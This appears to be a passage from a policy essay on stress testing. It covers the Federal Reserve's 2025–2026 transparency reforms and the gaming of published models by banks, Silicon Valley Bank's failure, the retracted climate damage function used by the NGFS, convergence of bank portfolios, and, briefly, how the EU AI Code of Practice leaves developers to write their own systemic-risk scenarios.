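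An earlier warning would not necessarily have saved the companies. To meet a sudden increase in the capital requirement, they would have had to sell a lot of new shares, charge more for guarantees or shrink. Frame and colleagues think these steps could have made mortgages harder to get and the crisis worse. A test that shows little risk for years and then suddenly requires much more capital isn't much help, even if its final result is right.

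### Why OFHEO left the model alone

The 1992 law required OFHEO to consult the public on the test, to publish it, and to describe it in enough detail for anyone with the data to run it. Mark Kinsey, OFHEO's acting director, told Congress in 1999 that the model could not be "a black box", because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac needed to anticipate their capital requirements. OFHEO therefore published every equation and parameter. Any serious change to the model would have required another consultation, and the first had taken years.

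Publication also let the companies plan around a known formula, which made the test a compliance exercise. Frame and colleagues argue that this gave the companies less reason to invest in their own risk management and would have allowed them to take risks that the model missed. Their data are weaker evidence that the companies took such risks. Credit scores on new loans fell only slightly, and the share of the companies' loans without full documentation grew modestly from around 10 percent in early 2005.

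Politics probably mattered as well. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. OFHEO relied on Congress for its budget every year, and while it was investigating Fannie Mae's accounts, a draft budget for 2005 would have withheld the agency's money until it had a new director. An agency in that position has good reason not to reopen a rule that the companies find acceptable, whether or not the rule is public.

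The case therefore shows how a published stress test can become outdated, but not how much publication was to blame. The same weak agency might have let a secret model become outdated too. The case does clearly show that a regulator needs both the power to update its models and a routine for doing so.

### What publication can correct

Publishing a scenario or model before it takes effect lets outsiders look for mistakes. When the Federal Reserve first invited comments on its scenarios, in October 2025, one commenter noticed a plus sign in an equation that should have had a minus sign. The Federal Reserve said the error was only in the published description, so correcting it did not change the scenario. A more useful comment came from someone who had tried to reproduce the fall in output in the draft scenario and got about 4.1 percent instead of the published 4.8 percent. The Federal Reserve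 had not explained how it set two of the model's inputs, potential output and the natural rate of unemployment, so it added those details.

Banks also argue that they are entitled to notice. Their stress capital buffers are legal requirements, so one commenter said that the scenarios and models behind them have the force of law. In *Stress Testing*, the Bank Policy Institute (2024), which lobbies for large American banks, compared a secret model to a speed limit that drivers learn about only when they are fined. It was replying to a paper by Daniel Tarullo, who oversaw the Federal Reserve's stress tests until 2017.

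Secrecy also prevents a bank from predicting its next capital requirement, so it has to hold spare capital in case the requirement rises, and it gets only one quarter to comply. The institute says this makes loans and other products more expensive. But the spare capital also makes the bank safer, so some of what banks count as a cost benefits everyone else.

The institute's strongest claim is that the Federal Reserve's models are "quite poor". It points out that banks run the same scenario through their own, more detailed models and usually get smaller losses. But the banks' models might be wrong instead, particularly since a bank benefits from a low estimate. Publication would help settle this, because outsiders could compare the Federal Reserve's projections with what later happened to similar loans.

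### How banks could exploit it

Tarullo compared publishing the scenarios and models in advance to giving students their exam questions. One of his examples concerns credit scores. To illustrate with invented numbers, a model might project the same 3 percent loss on all borrowers with scores from 680 to 720, when actual losses are 4 percent at the bottom of that range and 2 percent at the top. If banks lend evenly across the range, 3 percent is right on average. But a bank that knows where the range starts can lend mostly to people with scores just above 680 and charge them more interest. Its projected loss would still be 3 percent, while its true losses would be close to 4 percent.

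In his 2025 *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Michael Barr said he expects banks to use the published models in other ways too. They could adjust their balance sheets around the test date, or buy hedges that reduce losses in the official scenario but would be unrealistic to keep through a real crisis. If several banks found the same weak point in the models, they might all buy the same assets. Barr also thinks banks will hold less capital above their requirements once they can predict those requirements, and will put less effort into managing risks the test doesn't cover.

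The Bank Policy Institute considers these fears greatly exaggerated. It says banks plan their businesses over the medium to long term, so they won't rebuild them around small quirks in a model. It also says only about a dozen banks have a buffer above the 2.5 percent minimum, so the others have little to gain. Regulators already publish their ordinary capital rules in full, and few people argue that those should be secret. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because one purpose of the stress test is to catch risks that the ordinary rules miss. The test adds less protection if banks can optimise against both.

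The danger that banks will adjust their balance sheets to suit a published scenario depends partly on timing. The Federal Reserve used to publish its scenario in February and apply it to balance sheets from the end of December, when it was too late for banks to change them. In the 2026 round, it published the draft on October 24, 2025, which gave banks almost ten weeks to adjust before the end of December. A bank could do little about its loan book in that time, but it could quickly sell securities or buy hedges. The market shock was harder to exploit because it applied to trading positions from October 17, a week before the draft came out.

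Governor Lisa Cook accepted that early publication could let banks adjust their balance sheets, but said the freeze on buffers limited the problem in 2026, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*. A bank gains little by gaming a test that cannot change its requirement. The Federal Reserve had also proposed moving the test's starting date to September 30, mainly to have final data in time. If it kept publishing drafts in October, the earlier date would stop banks from adjusting to that year's scenario. Banks could still prepare for the published models and severity rules, which change more slowly.

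### How predictable the results already were

Secrecy protects a stress test only if banks can't work out the results without seeing the models. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala examined this in 2015, using the Federal Reserve's published results for individual banks. Among banks that took part in both 2013 and 2014, projected losses in the two tests were almost perfectly correlated. A bank could therefore have used its 2013 result to estimate roughly how it would compare with others in 2014. They concluded that the tests were becoming more predictable and so probably less informative, and suggested using more varied scenarios.

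The Bank Policy Institute complains of the opposite problem, that some banks' buffers have risen or fallen a lot with no sign that their risks had changed. Both can be true, since projected losses are only part of the calculation. The institute blames much of the instability on the revenue models, which give a lot of weight to a bank's performance in the previous year. Small changes also matter more for a buffer than for a ranking. If a bank's capital ratio falls by 3.5 points one year and 3.0 the next, its rank may stay the same, but its buffer drops by half a percentage point.

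Glasserman and Tangirala's findings weaken the case for secrecy, because banks could predict a good deal without the models. But the findings don't show that publishing the models is harmless. A bank that knows its approximate losses still needs the models to work out how the projection would respond if it made a particular kind of loan, and that is the knowledge it would use to game the test.

There is little direct evidence on how much banks would change their behaviour. According to Barr, the Federal Reserve's 2025 proposal acknowledged that gaming would increase but did not estimate its effect on capital. Even a rough estimate, based for example on how banks changed their portfolios after earlier disclosures, would have been useful.

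### The October 2025 proposal

The Federal Reserve announced in December 2024 that it would revise the stress test. The same month, groups representing large banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs, sued it for more transparency and a say in the rules, 鲍 reports. Michelle Bowman later said she was disappointed that the Federal Reserve had acted only once a lawsuit was inevitable, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

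On October 24, 2025, the Federal Reserve issued two notices, which its staff described in a memo to the Board (Federal Reserve 2025). In one, it published the models for comment, added more detailed rules for the scenarios, and set out a process for consulting the public every year. In the other, it published the draft scenarios for 2026. It argued that a bank could plan its capital better, and so lend more, if it understood the requirements attached to each line of business.

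Barr voted against the proposal, objecting to its changes to the models as well as to the danger of gaming. He calculated that the new models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised banks' projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, or roughly $115 billion of capital. The Federal Reserve said that a new revenue model would largely offset this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model would rely on estimates from the banks, which would have a reason to make them optimistic.

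He also complained that the Federal Reserve published the models at the same time as it asked whether publishing them was a good idea. A consultation normally leaves that kind of choice open, but the Federal Reserve cannot take the models back. If the comments had persuaded it that disclosure was a mistake, it would have had to change the models substantially to make them secret again.

Barr (2025) had offered an alternative a month earlier in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*. He wanted to separate capital levels from the test results and fit them more closely to each bank's condition, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). Tarullo had also concluded that the threat of gaming might justify ending the test's direct role in capital requirements. Their argument has some force because advance notice is much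 harder to justify when a bad result has no automatic legal consequence. But supervisors would then have more discretion over each bank's capital, and banks would probably find that even less predictable.

### The first public comments on a scenario

The public had 38 days to comment on the 2026 scenarios and submitted five comments. One commenter welcomed the consultation as necessary to comply with the law, and another called it logical. A third opposed it, arguing that banks could now influence the severity of their own test. This commenter also expected scenarios to become repetitive and tied to past events, and warned that banks could sue over every step of the design.

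The Federal Reserve accepted part of that trade-off in its reply, saying that aiming for a particular overall severity makes scenarios more predictable but puts less emphasis on the risks that stand out in a given year. If commercial property looked unusually risky one year, for instance, a supervisor with more freedom could build the whole scenario around it. The severity rules allow some of this discretion, and the Federal Reserve faced pressure both to widen it and, from another commenter, to narrow it.

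The consultation also required the Federal Reserve to publish the draft before year-end economic data were available, so it estimated the starting values and updated them later. A government shutdown delayed some of the data. One commenter complained that the rules for updating the values were unclear, and the Federal Reserve published a fuller explanation. Barr had warned that running this process every year, then answering all the comments before the test, could be too much for the existing staff.

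In 2026 the scenario could not affect any bank's buffer, and banks were also preparing comments, due on February 21, on the much larger proposal about the models. They may comment much more on a scenario that will set their capital requirements.

### Freezing the buffers

When the Federal Reserve froze banks' stress capital buffers in February 2026, Bowman argued that waiting for comments would improve the "transparency, effectiveness, and fairness" of its models (quoted in RegReport, *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests*, 2026). It makes little sense for a regulator to set a legal requirement with a model it is about to replace.

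In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) dissented from the freeze on capital buffers. He had predicted that public comment would make the tests stagnate, and said this was now happening because the freeze left buffers at "outdated levels". He wanted the Federal Reserve to use the 2026 test, which reflected the risks banks were now taking.

Barr was right that the buffers were out of date. But later results showed that most of the affected banks would have had lower buffers without the freeze, so it didn't simply favour the industry. The freeze also happened during the move to a new system. If the Federal Reserve keeps postponing updates in ordinary years because it hasn't finished answering comments, that will be much stronger evidence for Barr's view.

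### The final rules of September 2026

Bowman said on September 18 that public comments had led to two new provisions in the final framework (Campbell 2026, *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*). The Board approved the reforms six to one on September 30 (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Barr cast the only vote against. 鲍 describes two rules that closely follow the 2025 proposals.

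The first rule requires the Federal Reserve to invite comments every year on its scenarios and on major changes to its models. It also updates the severity rules and the testing calendar, and introduces the two market shocks for the largest trading banks. Only the larger of a bank's two losses counts, which makes the test harder to game than averaging them would. Suppose a bank would lose $10 billion in either shock, then buys hedges that eliminate its loss in one of them. Its counted loss would still be $10 billion under the new rule, whereas averaging would reduce it to $5 billion.

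The second rule introduces the two-year averaging of buffers for banks that took part in consecutive tests. Averaging starts in 2028 so that it includes only tests whose models have been through public comment. The Federal Reserve expects the reforms to cut the yearly volatility of capital requirements by about half, without materially changing their overall level.

Averaging alone could produce a reduction of that size. If xₜ is a bank's result in year t, its buffer would normally change from one year to the next by xₜ − xₜ₋₁, ignoring the 2.5 percent minimum. With averaging, the change is

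(xₜ + xₜ₋₁)/2 − (xₜ₋₁ + xₜ₋₂)/2 = (xₜ − xₜ₋₂)/2

If the results vary at random around a steady level, results two years apart typically differ by as much as results one year apart, so averaging two years' results typically halves the yearly change in the buffer. For example, a bank with results of 3, 3, 5 and 3 percent would have buffers of 3, 4 and 4 percent from the second year, instead of 3, 5 and 3.

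Averaging makes the buffer respond more slowly when a bank's risk really changes. If the result of 5 percent came from a lasting move into riskier loans, the bank would have a buffer of 4 percent for a year before reaching 5. Averaging works well if most of the yearly variation comes from the scenarios and models, as the banks say, but less well if it comes from what banks are doing. A bank that is growing quickly in a risky market probably has the greatest need for a buffer that keeps up with its risk.

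Bowman said the reforms keep the test resilient by making it transparent, detailed and sensitive to risk. She thinks the public will have more assurance that the losses and capital requirements reflect the risks banks take. The Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association welcomed the rules and expect them to make the test more accurate and help banks plan. Barr warned in 2025 that the changes would "significantly weaken the stress test and, consequently, bank resilience".

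Like OFHEO's system, the new one includes published models and public consultation on major changes. But its scenario changes every year, and the Federal Reserve, unlike OFHEO, doesn't depend on Congress for its budget. Only major model changes need public comment, so the Federal Reserve could still refit its models to new data each year if it treats that as routine. If it treated every new estimate as a major change, banks could contest each one, and staff might avoid updates whose benefits seemed too small to justify a dispute.

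The revenue model will be an early test of this. The 60-day consultation covers non-interest income, one of the areas where Barr had expected banks to make rosy estimates. Banks know a lot about their own fees and trading income, so their comments could improve the model. But they also benefit if it projects more income, so the Federal Reserve will have to judge which suggestions make the forecast more accurate and which only make the banks' results look better.

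## Omitted risks and errors that every user shares

Revision and public comment can correct only the problems that someone notices. A common scenario that omits a risk can leave many banks unprepared for it, whereas a risk that one bank overlooks in its own planning may harm only that bank. Users also inherit any errors in the models and data behind the scenario. Even an accurate scenario can make the financial system more fragile if banks all respond by moving into the same kinds of lending.

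### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served mostly technology and life sciences companies, failed on March 10, 2023, with about $212 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve, its main federal supervisor, reviewed the failure that spring. SVB had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as start-ups deposited money they had raised from investors. Deposit insurance didn't cover most of that money, and SVB put much of it into long-term bonds.

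Existing bonds lose value when interest rates rise, because new bonds pay more. The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate by 4.5 percentage points in the year before SVB failed. On March 8, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and was trying to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the day after. The two amounts together were about 85 percent of the bank's deposits. In the 2008 run on Washington Mutual, customers withdrew $19 billion over 16 days.

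The Federal Reserve had never put SVB through a supervisory stress test. According to the Federal Reserve, SVB ran its own annual capital stress tests from 2014 until 2018, when a new law ended that requirement for banks of its size. SVB became subject to the supervisory test after it passed $100 billion in assets in 2021, but the rules allowed a long transition, so its first test would have been in 2024. Under the old rules, it would have been tested every year from 2020.

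A test in 2022 would have used a scenario in which interest rates moved the wrong way. The table compares the Federal Reserve's *2022 Stress Test Scenarios* (2022), which ran to early 2025, with conditions just before SVB failed:

| | End of 2021 | Severely adverse scenario | Baseline scenario | Early March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 4.25% | Rises to 10% | Falls to 3.5% | 3.6% |
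| 3-month Treasury rate | About 0% | Stays near 0% | Rises to 1.5% | About 5% |
| 10-year Treasury yield | 1.5% | Falls to 0.75% | Rises to 2.5% | About 4% |

SVB's bonds would have gained value in the severely adverse scenario. The global market shock that year did include higher Treasury yields, but it applied only to banks with large trading operations. According to CU Times' *Feds Bank Tests Overlooked Risk of Rapid Rise in Interest Rates* (2023), only the 2013 and 2015 scenarios had departed from the usual recession with falling inflation and short-term rates. The 2023 test again assumed falling rates, as Bank Director's *Dispatches From the Last War* (2023) pointed out, but the Federal Reserve had published that scenario a month before SVB failed.

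The severity rules explain much of this pattern. Barr (2023), in *Multiple Scenarios in Stress Testing*, noted that the high unemployment and falling house prices they require have usually come with low inflation and falling interest rates. Two economists at the American Bankers Association, Hrung and Rothenberg (2023), made a similar argument in *Comparative stress testing in the U.S. and Switzerland*, using data going back to 1948. They found a correlation of −0.10 between changes in unemployment and changes in the 3-month Treasury rate, or −0.20 excluding the years after 2008. They concluded that a plausible scenario that starts from rising unemployment is unlikely to include a jump in interest rates.

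But these correlations are weak. With a correlation of −0.20, changes in unemployment account for only 4 percent of the variation in interest rate changes, so history hardly rules out a recession with high rates. Hrung and Rothenberg suggest starting some scenarios from inflation or Treasury yields instead.

### Whether a test would have caught it

A scenario with rising rates might not have revealed SVB's weakness either. Greg Feldberg, a former Federal Reserve analyst now at Yale, told Congress in 2024 that such a test would probably have been useful but "might not have done the trick". He cited an analysis by Francisco Covas of the Bank Policy Institute, a bank lobby group, who found that higher rates would also have raised SVB's projected interest income, offsetting some of the losses on its bonds. Feldberg acknowledged that Covas might be "talking his book". However, the International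 Monetary Fund had also said in 2020 that stress tests may not be the best way to deal with interest rate risk.

Silicon Valley Bank's models showed its interest income rising with interest rates. In late 2022 that income fell as rates rose, because customers withdrew money or moved it to accounts that paid more. If the Federal Reserve's models had relied on the same assumption about depositors, they would also have overestimated the bank's income in any scenario with rising rates.

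The result would also have depended on which losses counted. SVB reported a CET1 ratio of 12.1 percent at the end of 2022. The rules allowed it to ignore paper losses on bonds it might sell. Counting those losses would have reduced the ratio to 10.4 percent, still far above the 7 percent it needed. SVB had a further paper loss of about $15 billion on bonds it planned to hold until they matured, which was more than its entire CET1 capital of $13.7 billion. This second loss would not have counted under the old or new rules. Ignoring it is reasonable if depositors stay, because the bank can then wait for the bonds to pay out in full.

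Simpler checks would have done better. Paul Kupiec (2023) told the Senate that SVB's ordinary regulatory reports were enough to show that it was probably insolvent at market prices. Feldberg points to an international standard that American regulators never adopted. Under it, supervisors calculate how much a sudden change in interest rates would reduce the value of a bank's assets minus its debts, and a bank is an outlier if the fall exceeds 15 percent of its Tier 1 capital. SVB's annual reports showed that a two-point rise in rates would have cut that value by 22 percent in 2020 and 35 percent in 2021. Those figures are percentages of that value rather than of Tier 1 capital, but Feldberg says there is "no doubt" that SVB would have breached the standard. The calculation is a sensitivity test, so supervisors can run it without a plausible story about why rates rise.

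From July 2022, SVB repeatedly failed its own internal test of whether it had enough cash to survive heavy withdrawals, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*. At the end of August it was about $18 billion short of what it would need over 30 days. In October managers changed two assumptions, which cut the modelled requirement by about $13 billion without adding any cash.

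SVB's managers dealt with interest rate risk in much the same way. The bank had breached its own long-term limits on and off since 2017. In April 2022 its managers began assuming that deposits would stay longer, which lowered the measured risk, and over the same period they removed hedges against rising rates. Supervisors knew about the cash shortfall but accepted the bank's description of it as "operational".

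A scenario with rising rates would therefore probably not have saved SVB, whose managers already had bad results and responded by changing the tests. Its absence may have mattered more for the rest of the industry. American banks had about $620 billion of paper losses on securities at the end of 2022, and such a scenario in 2021 would have made the tested banks examine this risk while they could still sell long-term bonds at good prices. The Federal Reserve has since suggested that supervisors supplement the stress test with reverse stress tests and "pre-mortem" exercises, in which they consider what could cause a particular bank to fail.

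### Tipping points in the climate scenarios

The NGFS scenarios leave out tipping points, which are thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes in ways that are hard to reverse. Past one such threshold, the Greenland ice sheet might keep melting for centuries even if temperatures stopped rising. The NGFS acknowledged in December 2025 that its estimates of physical risk cover only some climate phenomena and omit, for example, tipping points and sea-level rise. The estimates also don't account for future adaptation.

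The scenarios underestimate losses by leaving out tipping points and rising seas, but overestimate them by leaving out adaptation, such as new sea walls. It isn't clear which effect is bigger in a typical case. In the worst cases, the scenarios are very likely too mild, because adaptation has limits and some tipping points would cause enormous damage.

The gap matters little for a five-year business loan, since most tipping points would take decades or centuries to unfold. It matters more for a 30-year mortgage on a house near the coast, because prices there could fall as soon as buyers expect flooding, long before it happens.

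The NGFS discloses that it omits the cost of tipping points, and reminds banks that they are still responsible for their own risk management. But a user who downloads a path for economic output gets a single figure for each year, which in effect sets that cost at zero. Scientists can't yet supply a reliable number to use instead, so a separate extreme scenario, clearly labelled as unlikely, might be more useful than another term in the equation.

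### The damage function and its retraction

Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published *The economic commitment of climate change* in *Nature* in April 2024. They used about 40 years of data from more than 1,600 regions to estimate how temperature and rainfall affect economic growth. They projected that climate change would make world income about 19 percent lower by mid-century than it would otherwise have been (likely range 11 to 29 percent), largely regardless of emissions in the meantime. With high emissions, they projected a loss of about 62 percent by 2100.

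The NGFS adopted their damage function that November, in the fifth version of its long-term scenarios. It considered the function an improvement on earlier work partly because it included rainfall and temperature variability as well as average temperature. The other improvement was in how long the damage lasts, where the function fell between models in which a hot year lowers output only briefly and models in which it permanently reduces growth. Projected losses from gradual warming became several times larger, reaching about 15 percent of world output by 2050 in the Current Policies scenario.

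In August 2025 *Nature* published two critiques. Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang found that the results depended heavily on one country, Uzbekistan, whose economic data for the late 1990s contained errors. When they removed Uzbekistan, the projected loss for 2100 fell from 62 to 23 percent. Uzbekistan had such a large effect because its data showed implausibly large swings in output, and common statistical methods give extreme observations a lot of weight.

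Christof Schötz argued that the study had understated its uncertainty, because neighbouring regions tend to have similar weather and similar economic shocks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the regions come in groups of ten and that the errors within each group have a correlation of 0.5. The effective number of observations is then

1,600 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 290

An analyst who treated all 1,600 regions as independent would report a range of uncertainty less than half as wide as it should be.

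Kotz and colleagues released a revised analysis the same month. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) presents it as a response to the criticism. The researchers corrected the data for Uzbekistan, changed their method to handle such anomalies, and accounted for links between neighbouring regions. Their central estimate of mid-century damage fell only from 19 to 17 percent, but the range widened to 6 to 31 percent. They still concluded that mid-century damage would exceed the cost of limiting warming.

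Kotz and colleagues changed the data and the method together, so the small change in the central estimate doesn't show that the original error was harmless. The estimates for 2100 also seem far more sensitive than those for 2050, so the error matters most to users with long horizons.

According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), *Nature* judged the changes too extensive for a correction, and Kotz and colleagues retracted the paper on December 3, 2025. They took full responsibility and planned to submit a new version for peer review. They told Retraction Watch (2025) that they "broadly agree with the issues raised".

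The NGFS had put a notice on its website in August, nine months after it adopted the function. On the day of the retraction it explained which results the problem affected:

| Results in the NGFS scenarios | Affected? |
|---|---|
| Losses from gradual warming in the 2024 long-term scenarios, and economic variables that include them | Yes |
| Emissions, and the economic effects of climate policy alone | No, except in one run of an energy-economy model that also includes climate damage |
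| Losses from acute events such as floods and cyclones | No, because these come from the previous version |
| Short-term scenarios | No |

The NGFS told users to be aware of the retraction when interpreting and applying the results. This was honest but not very practical, because a bank that had already used the loss figures needed either replacements or an estimate of how wrong they might be, and the statement included neither. The NGFS said it would use an updated method in its next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026, with help from a new independent scientific advisory committee. Users have therefore had to work for about a year with loss figures based on a retracted paper.

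Official climate exercises largely escaped the error, mostly by luck, because supervisors had used versions of the scenarios released before the paper. Banks and companies that used the fifth version in their own planning were more exposed. The retraction doesn't mean that warming will cost little. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* argues that a dispute over the true damage figure does not remove the threat.

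### Why shared errors don't cancel out

When many institutions make separate estimates, their mistakes partly cancel out. If n banks each estimate the same loss with a typical error of σ, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Suppose 25 banks each have a typical error of 5 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the average of their estimates is typically off by 1 point. If they all use the same damage function, their errors are perfectly correlated and the average is typically off by 5 points. With a correlation of 0.5, the typical error is still 3.6 points, so averaging helps less than banks might expect when they use different models with much of the same data.

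But many more people check a shared model. Bearpark and colleagues could examine the Potsdam data because the data were public, and one notice from the NGFS then alerted users everywhere. If each bank had kept a private damage function, a similar mistake might never have been found. The NGFS could keep most of this advantage and reduce the risk of a shared error by publishing results for two or three damage functions side by side. Users would also see how much the results depend on the choice of function.

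### Banks that prepare for the same test

Ben Bernanke warned in 2013 that if the Federal Reserve disclosed its models in full, banks might adopt them in place of their own. He called the result a "model monoculture", in which every bank would have the same blind spots and could suffer the same failure. *Gaming the Test* (Barbieri, Cuzzola and Halaj, 2025) lists another possible side effect of common scenarios, which is that banks may all reduce their risks in similar ways and come to hold the same assets, whichever models they use.

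Falk Bräuning and José Fillat, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, studied whether this happened in the United States. In *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Banks' Portfolio Similarity* (2025), they found that the portfolios of the largest American banks have become more alike since 2012, which they take as the start of regular stress testing. They used banks' overall balance sheets and records of individual loans. The loan records help show whether lending fell because the bank chose to lend less or because borrowers wanted less.

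Banks cut back on the loans that caused the largest losses in the stress tests. In an earlier paper, *Stress testing effects on portfolio similarities among large US Banks*, Bräuning and Fillat found that banks with poor results tended to make their portfolios more like those of banks with good results. This makes it more likely that the tests caused the change, since a general trend such as low interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern.

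*How Regulatory Stress Tests Affect Bank Lending* (Bräuning and Fillat, 2021) ends its sample in 2016 because new international capital rules came in after that. Its evidence is therefore about an earlier form of the test, in which the Federal Reserve could object to a bank's plans to pay dividends, and doesn't cover the stress capital buffer, which began in 2020.

They also found that each bank became more diversified while the banking system as a whole became more concentrated. For example, suppose there are three banks of equal size, where one lends only for mortgages, one only to businesses and one only on commercial property. The stress test is harsh on commercial property, so all three end up with half their loans in mortgages and half in business loans. Each bank now has two kinds of loan instead of one, but the system as a whole has gone from three kinds to two.

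Suppose also that a bank fails if it loses more than 8 percent of its loans. The number of failures then depends on how bad the next shock is:

| Loss on business loans | Failures with specialised banks | Failures with identical banks |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | One bank, which loses 12% | None, since each loses 6% |
| 20% | One bank, which loses 20% | All three, since each loses 10% |

Similar portfolios can protect banks from a moderate shock but make a very large one worse. Bräuning and Fillat found that the banks' contributions to systemic risk had increased, which suggests that the danger is real.

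The same shift had costs and benefits outside the banks. In a 2020 paper, Bräuning and Fillat found that firms that relied on banks with poor test results could not replace the lost credit and invested less. But the tests also slowed lending at the most vulnerable banks during a credit boom, so those banks should be stronger when a recession arrives. Supervisors want some of this effect, since a test that didn't change any bank's lending would be of little use.

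Other research is more favourable to stress tests. Barr cites a 2020 study by Sahin, de Haan and Neretina, which found that banks subject to the test were less exposed to common systemic risks. Both findings could be right, because banks can become more alike and safer at the same time.

The industry answers worries about gaming by saying that banks don't run their businesses around the test, and the same answer would apply to worries about convergence. The Bank Policy Institute says banks' own models usually give smaller losses than the official ones. If so, banks had not simply copied the official models, at least in 2024. This is decent evidence that banks' models have not all become alike, although the Federal Reserve had not yet published its models in full. It is much weaker evidence that their assets have not, because Bräuning and Fillat found that banks did cut the loans that hurt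 them most in the test.

The scenarios that combined a recession with falling interest rates may also have encouraged banks to buy long-term government bonds, which gain value when rates fall, though there is little evidence for this. Banks had other reasons to buy bonds, because deposits at American banks grew rapidly during the pandemic while demand for loans was weak. SVB also bought many bonds without ever taking the stress test.

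### An accidental check in March 2020

The pandemic offered an unusual chance to compare a scenario with a real crisis. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Scenarios* (2020) came out in February of that year, just before markets collapsed. Schroeder (2020), in *Coronavirus slowdown starts to rival Fed's doomsday bank stress test scenario*, reported for Reuters on March 25 that conditions were already beginning to match it. By the end of the year, the comparison looked like this:

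| | 2020 severely adverse scenario | What happened in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected share price volatility (VIX index) | 70 | 83 |
| Lowest 10-year Treasury yield | 0.75% | About 0.5% |
| Largest fall in share prices | 50% | 34% |
| Peak unemployment | 10% | 14.8% |
| House prices | Down 28% | Up about 10% |

Events in February and the following weeks showed that the scenario's jump in volatility was plausible. Unemployment rose further and much faster than in the scenario. But the comparison supports the Federal Reserve's assumptions about markets much more than its estimates of bank losses. Governments gave households and businesses enormous support, the Federal Reserve bought huge amounts of bonds, and house prices rose, so most of the loan losses that a normal recession would have caused never occurred.

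SIFMA lobbies for securities firms and, unlike Reuters, had a stake in the test's results, because a harsher market shock raises capital requirements for its largest members. SIFMA's *The Fed & CCAR 2020* (2020) called the assumptions behind the market shock overly conservative. It also objected when the Federal Reserve added pandemic scenarios to that year's test, arguing that they could raise banks' new capital buffers just when the economy needed credit.

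After the Federal Reserve published its draft market shock for 2026, SIFMA's *Assessing the Empirical Validity of the Federal Reserve's 2026 Global Market Shock* (2025) argued that most of the shock's price moves exceed historical extremes, and that those extremes did not occur together. It suggested dropping the shock or making it milder. SIFMA may be right about the past, since even in March 2020 different markets hit their worst points on different days. But the VIX had its highest close on record that month, so a supervisor who had limited the scenario to earlier extremes would have made it too mild.

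The Federal Reserve's scenario design assumes that interest rates fall as unemployment rises. That happened in 2020, which is partly why that year's scenario matched the markets well. In 2022, rates fell in the scenario built on the same design, but actual rates rose.

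## What AI developers and regulators use in place of common scenarios

Each AI developer mostly writes its own harm scenarios, and even the EU's detailed rules for the most advanced models allow this. The resulting problem is the opposite of the one in banking, where banks that all prepare for the same scenario can share the same blind spots.

### Scenarios under the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh explain in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2026) that the Act uses this phrase for risks that come specifically from highly capable models and could do wide harm, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. In banking, the same phrase means risks to the whole financial system.

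A company can rely on a voluntary Code of Practice to comply with the law or show its compliance in another way, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*. The rules took effect in August 2025, and the Commission was due to start enforcing them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Under the Code, whose text is available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company first lists the systemic risks its model could pose. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the four that every company must include: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The company then writes scenarios for each risk, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. It may release the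 model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and must explain that judgement in a report to the EU's AI Office.

The measure on scenarios is a single sentence calling for "appropriate systemic risk scenarios, including regarding the number and level of detail". One company could describe cyberattacks in a paragraph, another could work through 20 attacks step by step, and each could argue that its choice was appropriate. Companies can also choose how to express their estimates, so one may call a risk "moderate" while another gives a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros.

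Each company defines its own risk tiers, the levels of capability it uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The company has to justify its tiers, but different companies can set them at different levels.

| | US bank stress test | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the kind of risk | The Federal Reserve | The Code names four, and the developer looks for others |
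| Who writes the scenario | The Federal Reserve | The developer |
| Who estimates the result | The Federal Reserve, with its own models | The developer |
| Who sets the acceptable level | The Federal Reserve | The developer, with a justification |

Suppose two companies have equally capable models and both assess cyberattacks. The first uses a scenario in which amateurs attack small firms, and finds that its model raises their chance of success from 2 to 10 percent. The second uses one in which a government's hackers attack a power grid, and finds a rise from 50 to 55 percent. The first model seems to make attackers five times as successful and the second seems to make little difference, even though both companies did their assessments honestly. To compare the models, a regulator would have to ask each company to run the other's scenario as well.

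Comparing the companies' broader policies also takes a lot of work. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the Code. Each company had published its framework under a different name and had last updated it in a different month of 2025.

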